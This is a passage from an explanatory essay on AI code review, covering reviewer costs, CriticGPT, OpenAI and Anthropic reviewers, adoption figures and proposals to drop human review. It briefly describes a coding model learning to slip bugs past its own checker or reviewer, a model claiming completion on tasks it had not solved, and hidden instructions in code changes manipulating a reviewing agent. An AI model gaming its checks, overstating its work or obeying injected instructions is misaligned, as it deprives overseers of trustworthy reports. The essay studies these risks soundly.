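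This shows that people do not read all the code, but it doesn't show that they can't. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, according to a figure cited in *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026). If output tripled and each line took as long to read as before, review would take 30% to 45% of their time. A company could accept that, but it would lose much of the time that the agents had saved.

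### The cost of checking

A coding agent may search a codebase and try several repairs before it settles on a patch. A reviewer can start from the patch and check ways it might fail. Trębacz and colleagues measured how much computation reviewing takes, using serious problems that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's code and that people had confirmed. They had GPT-5.1-Codex look for the same problems with different token budgets. The model found a large share of the problems even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. Extra tokens mostly reduced false alarms.

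The reviewer's recall (the share of known problems it found) was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. The saving may therefore be smallest for model-written code, which is the code the argument is about. The test also included only problems that a reviewer had already found, so it can't show how large a budget a reviewer would need to find the ones that every reviewer had missed.

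Yang, He and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost of this kind of search in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, choosing pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the project merged the change, and in the other half, somebody had reported it afterwards. The reviewing agents could search the repository and run code, but they weren't told that there was a bug.

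Claude Opus 5 included the bug in its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97 and just under ten minutes per pull request. If ten out of 100 pull requests contained a bug like those in the benchmark, reviewing all 100 would cost $297 and find about seven of the bugs, at roughly $41 each. Anthropic's review product, which runs several agents on each pull request, typically costs $15 to $25 per review and takes around 20 minutes.

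The cost of finding more bugs rises quickly. For the cheaper model GPT-5.6 Luna, greater reasoning effort raised the detection rate from 36% to 57% but multiplied the cost by 23. A cheap check can therefore find some of the faults, but approving a change requires confidence that no serious fault remains, and a cheap check that finds nothing is only weak evidence of this.

These prices also leave out the time people spend on the comments. In a talk about the reviewer she built with colleagues, Maja Trębacz recalled that she had first thought several of its comments on her own code were wrong. She discovered that the reviewer was right only after an hour of investigating.

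### From CriticGPT to OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI tested an early version of this idea in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), training a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to write criticisms of code. It paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and rate different criticisms of the altered code, then trained CriticGPT on the ratings.

In one example, a function was supposed to open files only inside the folder `/safedir`, but it checked only whether the file's path began with those characters. The check would also accept files in a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir_old`, and CriticGPT flagged this flaw.

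CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model's criticisms to the contractors' in 63% of cases. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. This is direct evidence that a person and a model can do better together, but only for single answers with no surrounding codebase. Trębacz had worked on CriticGPT, but she and her later colleagues judged it unsuitable for everyday use.

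The code reviewer OpenAI described in December 2025 can search the whole repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines, and training it specifically for review helped further. By then, the reviewer was checking every pull request at OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day outside the company.

The model reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written code. The reviewer may be less accurate on Codex's code, or the people in charge of that code may be less inclined to change it, and the two percentages aren't enough to tell which.

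### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues accept that their reviewer will miss some bugs so that it raises fewer false alarms, because developers bypass tools that waste their time. They want it to make the comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

Here C_saved is the cost of the problem that a correct comment would prevent, C_verification is the cost of having a person check the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage if the comment is wrong.

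Suppose a comment has a 70% chance of being right about a bug that would take five hours to deal with later. It takes 20 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 30. In minutes, the comment is worth

0.7 × 300 − 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 181.

The reviewer should clearly make it. More generally, a comment is worth making if

P(correct) > (C_verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm).

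This table applies the rule to some invented examples, with all costs in minutes:

| Comment | Cost saved | Cost of checking | Cost of a false alarm | Worth making if the chance it is right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 300 | 20 | 30 | 15% |
| Ordinary bug that is hard to confirm | 300 | 60 | 30 | 27% |
| Bug that would stop a service | 2,400 | 20 | 30 | 2% |
| Typing error in a private notebook | 2 | 5 | 10 | never |

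The calculation assumes that the author acts on every correct comment. If authors fixed only half of the correctly reported problems, the value of the first comment would fall from 181 minutes to 76.

The formula also affects what it means when a reviewer leaves no comment. A reviewer that followed the formula would not mention an ordinary bug that it thought was 10% likely. The absence of comments would then mean only that the reviewer had no suspicion worth an interruption, which is a much weaker claim than "this change is correct".

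### Separate checkers for training and review

OpenAI also uses automated checks to grade code while it trains its coding models, and Trębacz and colleagues treat these as separate from the reviewer they ship. During training, the model can be rewarded for writing a bug that the checks miss, while a false alarm wastes no one's time, so the checks should be over-sensitive. They can also use extra information about what each task required.

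The shipped reviewer usually has to infer what the developer wanted from an incomplete description, and developers trust it less when it raises false alarms. A single checker would be badly suited to at least one of the two jobs. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that a coding model trained too hard to pass its checker could learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, which would make later review harder.

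The same underlying model is both the author and the shipped reviewer. To find out whether Codex is learning to get past its own reviewer, the team compares how often the reviewer makes useful comments on Codex's code and on people's code. So far, they have found it similarly effective on both. However, this comparison would not reveal a fault that Codex misses both as author and as reviewer, because the reviewer would not comment on it.

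### What developers do with the comments

Models now routinely review code. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot, the site's AI coding tool, carries out more than one in five code reviews there and offers feedback in 71% of its reviews. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its model reviewer.

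Estimates of how often developers act on such comments vary widely. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on Python projects. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 review conversations from 2022 to November 2025. An earlier industrial study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), looked at how developers labelled a tool's comments. The studies measured different things:

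| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments that led the author to change the code | 46% on Codex's code, 53% on people's |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Comments that somebody marked as resolved | 73% for Copilot, 67% for Cursor, 55% for Codex |
| Zhong and colleagues | Suggested code that made it into the merged version | 17% for AI reviewers, 57% for people |
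| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | Comments labelled "Won't Fix" or "Closed" | 26% |
| Anthropic | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | less than 1% |

Marking a comment as resolved takes one click and does not prove that anyone fixed the problem. In August, GitHub began letting developers give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment (GitHub, 2026), which could make future figures more informative.

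An unresolved comment is also hard to interpret. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of such comments. In 114, the developer had accepted the suggestion but never marked it as resolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67, that the suggestion was wrong. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply, so most have no explanation.

Zhong and colleagues used the strictest measure, the share of AI suggestions that developers adopted, which was 17%. This understates how often the reviewer was useful. Of 383 suggestions they examined that developers had discussed but not adopted, 29% were incorrect, but in another 24% the developer had fixed the problem in a different way. Anthropic's figure can overstate the reviewer's usefulness, because it leaves out wrong comments that developers ignore without marking.

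These figures show that people act on a substantial share of model reviewers' comments, but they don't measure how often the comments are right. An author, especially another agent, may apply a suggestion that breaks working code, and a developer may dismiss a comment that an hour's work would have confirmed.

Developers also seem to check AI comments before acting on them. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 89% of those who answered the question had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. Only 4% mostly ignored the AI comments.

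Most respondents thought AI had improved the quality and speed of their reviews. Yet those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded developers are the most likely to use AI.

### Replacing human review

Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, would let agents take over most review. He argues that, in practice, a person reviewing hundreds of plausible lines of agent-written code that pass their tests is unlikely to find a subtle fault and is strongly tempted to approve. Requiring human approval therefore delays every change without providing real assurance. An agent can read the surrounding files, their history and the tests, and give every change the same scrutiny at any hour.

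He proposes that an independent agent should review each change and call in a person if the agent is uncertain or the change is risky. To reduce missed defects, he would require several agents to agree before a change goes in, and train them to answer "I don't know" when appropriate. People would still approve high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable. Some companies have gone further. StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", an instruction quoted by Newman and colleagues.

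Critics reply that only people can judge whether a change fits a system's long-term design. Monperrus answers that reviewers of individual changes mostly comment on surface defects and style, and that design should be handled in separate documents and reviews.

There is good evidence for parts of his case. Developers in Newman and colleagues' survey reported hurried and shallow reviews, so model judges would often not be replacing careful human reading. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 5 found 64% of the bugs that had got past human reviewers. Agents are also improving quickly. The detection rate over the whole benchmark rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) to 71.9% with Opus 5 (July 2026).

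However, the weaknesses of human review do not show that agents review code well. The proposal depends on the agent asking for help when it needs to, but a reviewer that misinterprets the task in the same way as the code's author has no basis for flagging its review as uncertain. Requiring several models to agree helps less than it seems to if they make the same errors. Monperrus also acknowledges that hidden instructions in a code change could manipulate the reviewing agent, and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

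Yang and colleagues' results also give some idea of what would be lost without people. They estimate that human reviewers and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the known bugs. This follows from how they built the benchmark. People had caught all the bugs in one half and none in the other, where the agent caught 64.2%, so the combined rate is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821.

Dropping the human reviewers would therefore mean missing about ten of every 100 known bugs. But many of those people reviewed code before coding agents increased the workload, and a hurried reviewer today might contribute less. The review agents' detection rate also fell by up to 25.5% on two large private codebases, where more of the bugs depended on knowledge not visible in the changed lines.

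### Supporting human judgment

Trębacz and colleagues describe their reviewer as a support tool and leave the decision to people. Anthropic's reviewer cannot approve pull requests. This arrangement is useful because developers don't have to trust the model's comments. If a comment names an input that makes the program fail, a developer can try that input.

A one-line change to a live service at Anthropic looked routine, but the model reviewer warned that it would break authentication. The engineer fixed it before the merge and later said they would not have noticed the problem on their own. A reviewer that catches bugs like this can be valuable even if it misses many others and some of its comments are wrong. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI also report that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes, but they give no figures.

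A model reviewer's benefit can disappear if people stop reading the changes it doesn't comment on. Suppose that ten of 100 changes contain a serious bug, that people would catch half of these by reading every change, and that a model reviewer would independently catch half as well. If people keep reading every change, only 2.5 bugs get through on average. If they read only the changes the model comments on, five get through, the same number as before the team had a model reviewer.

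There are signs that people start to rely on a clean review. Trębacz said in her talk that OpenAI was beginning to see this, though its monitoring did not suggest it was a major problem yet. A developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* worried that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it". Trębacz and colleagues tuned their reviewer to withhold uncertain comments, so this assumption would be especially mistaken about that reviewer.

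Comments can also distract from more important problems. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers received model-written reviews. These developers found a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones, than developers without such reviews. The reviews didn't save them any time.

OpenAI's position also conflicts with the argument's premise that people can't read all the code. In that case, they can't read every change that the reviewer passes without comment, so the lack of comment works as an approval, whatever the company calls it. A team could partly avoid this by having people read a random sample of those changes, which would also show how often the reviewer missed a problem.

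### Accepting only checks that were run

A stricter view is that neither an agent's report nor a reviewer's opinion should be enough to accept a change. Jarmak (2026) comes close to this view in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. In the system she recommends, an agent's claim that it has finished only triggers verification of its work. The work counts as complete only with independently observed evidence, such as the result of a test that someone other than the agent ran.

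The best argument for this rule is that a test result does not depend on how convincing the code looks. Jarmak reports a comparison of four models on 50 tasks in which one model submitted work for every task but solved only 44% of them. She also recommends recording, with each result, the exact versions of the code and the checker and the environment in which the check ran. Such a record would have revealed the reviews in Farrag's study in which the reviewer ran only its own fix, and the verdicts that Xu and Chen's software accepted from reviewer programs that had crashed.

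Current reviewers are far from this standard. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Both spent most of their steps reading and searching.

The main objection is that someone still has to decide what to run and what the result should be. Without an answer key, a model often makes these decisions, and it may misread the specification or choose inputs that miss the fault. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, only 30% of the patches that passed a model-written test were correct. Jarmak herself distinguishes between whether a check ran properly and whether it can tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Observing the run shows only whether the check ran properly.

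Some important questions are also hard to turn into a test. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of developers now spend more effort making sure that a change addresses the right problem. Running the code can show what a change does, but not whether it is the change the user needed.
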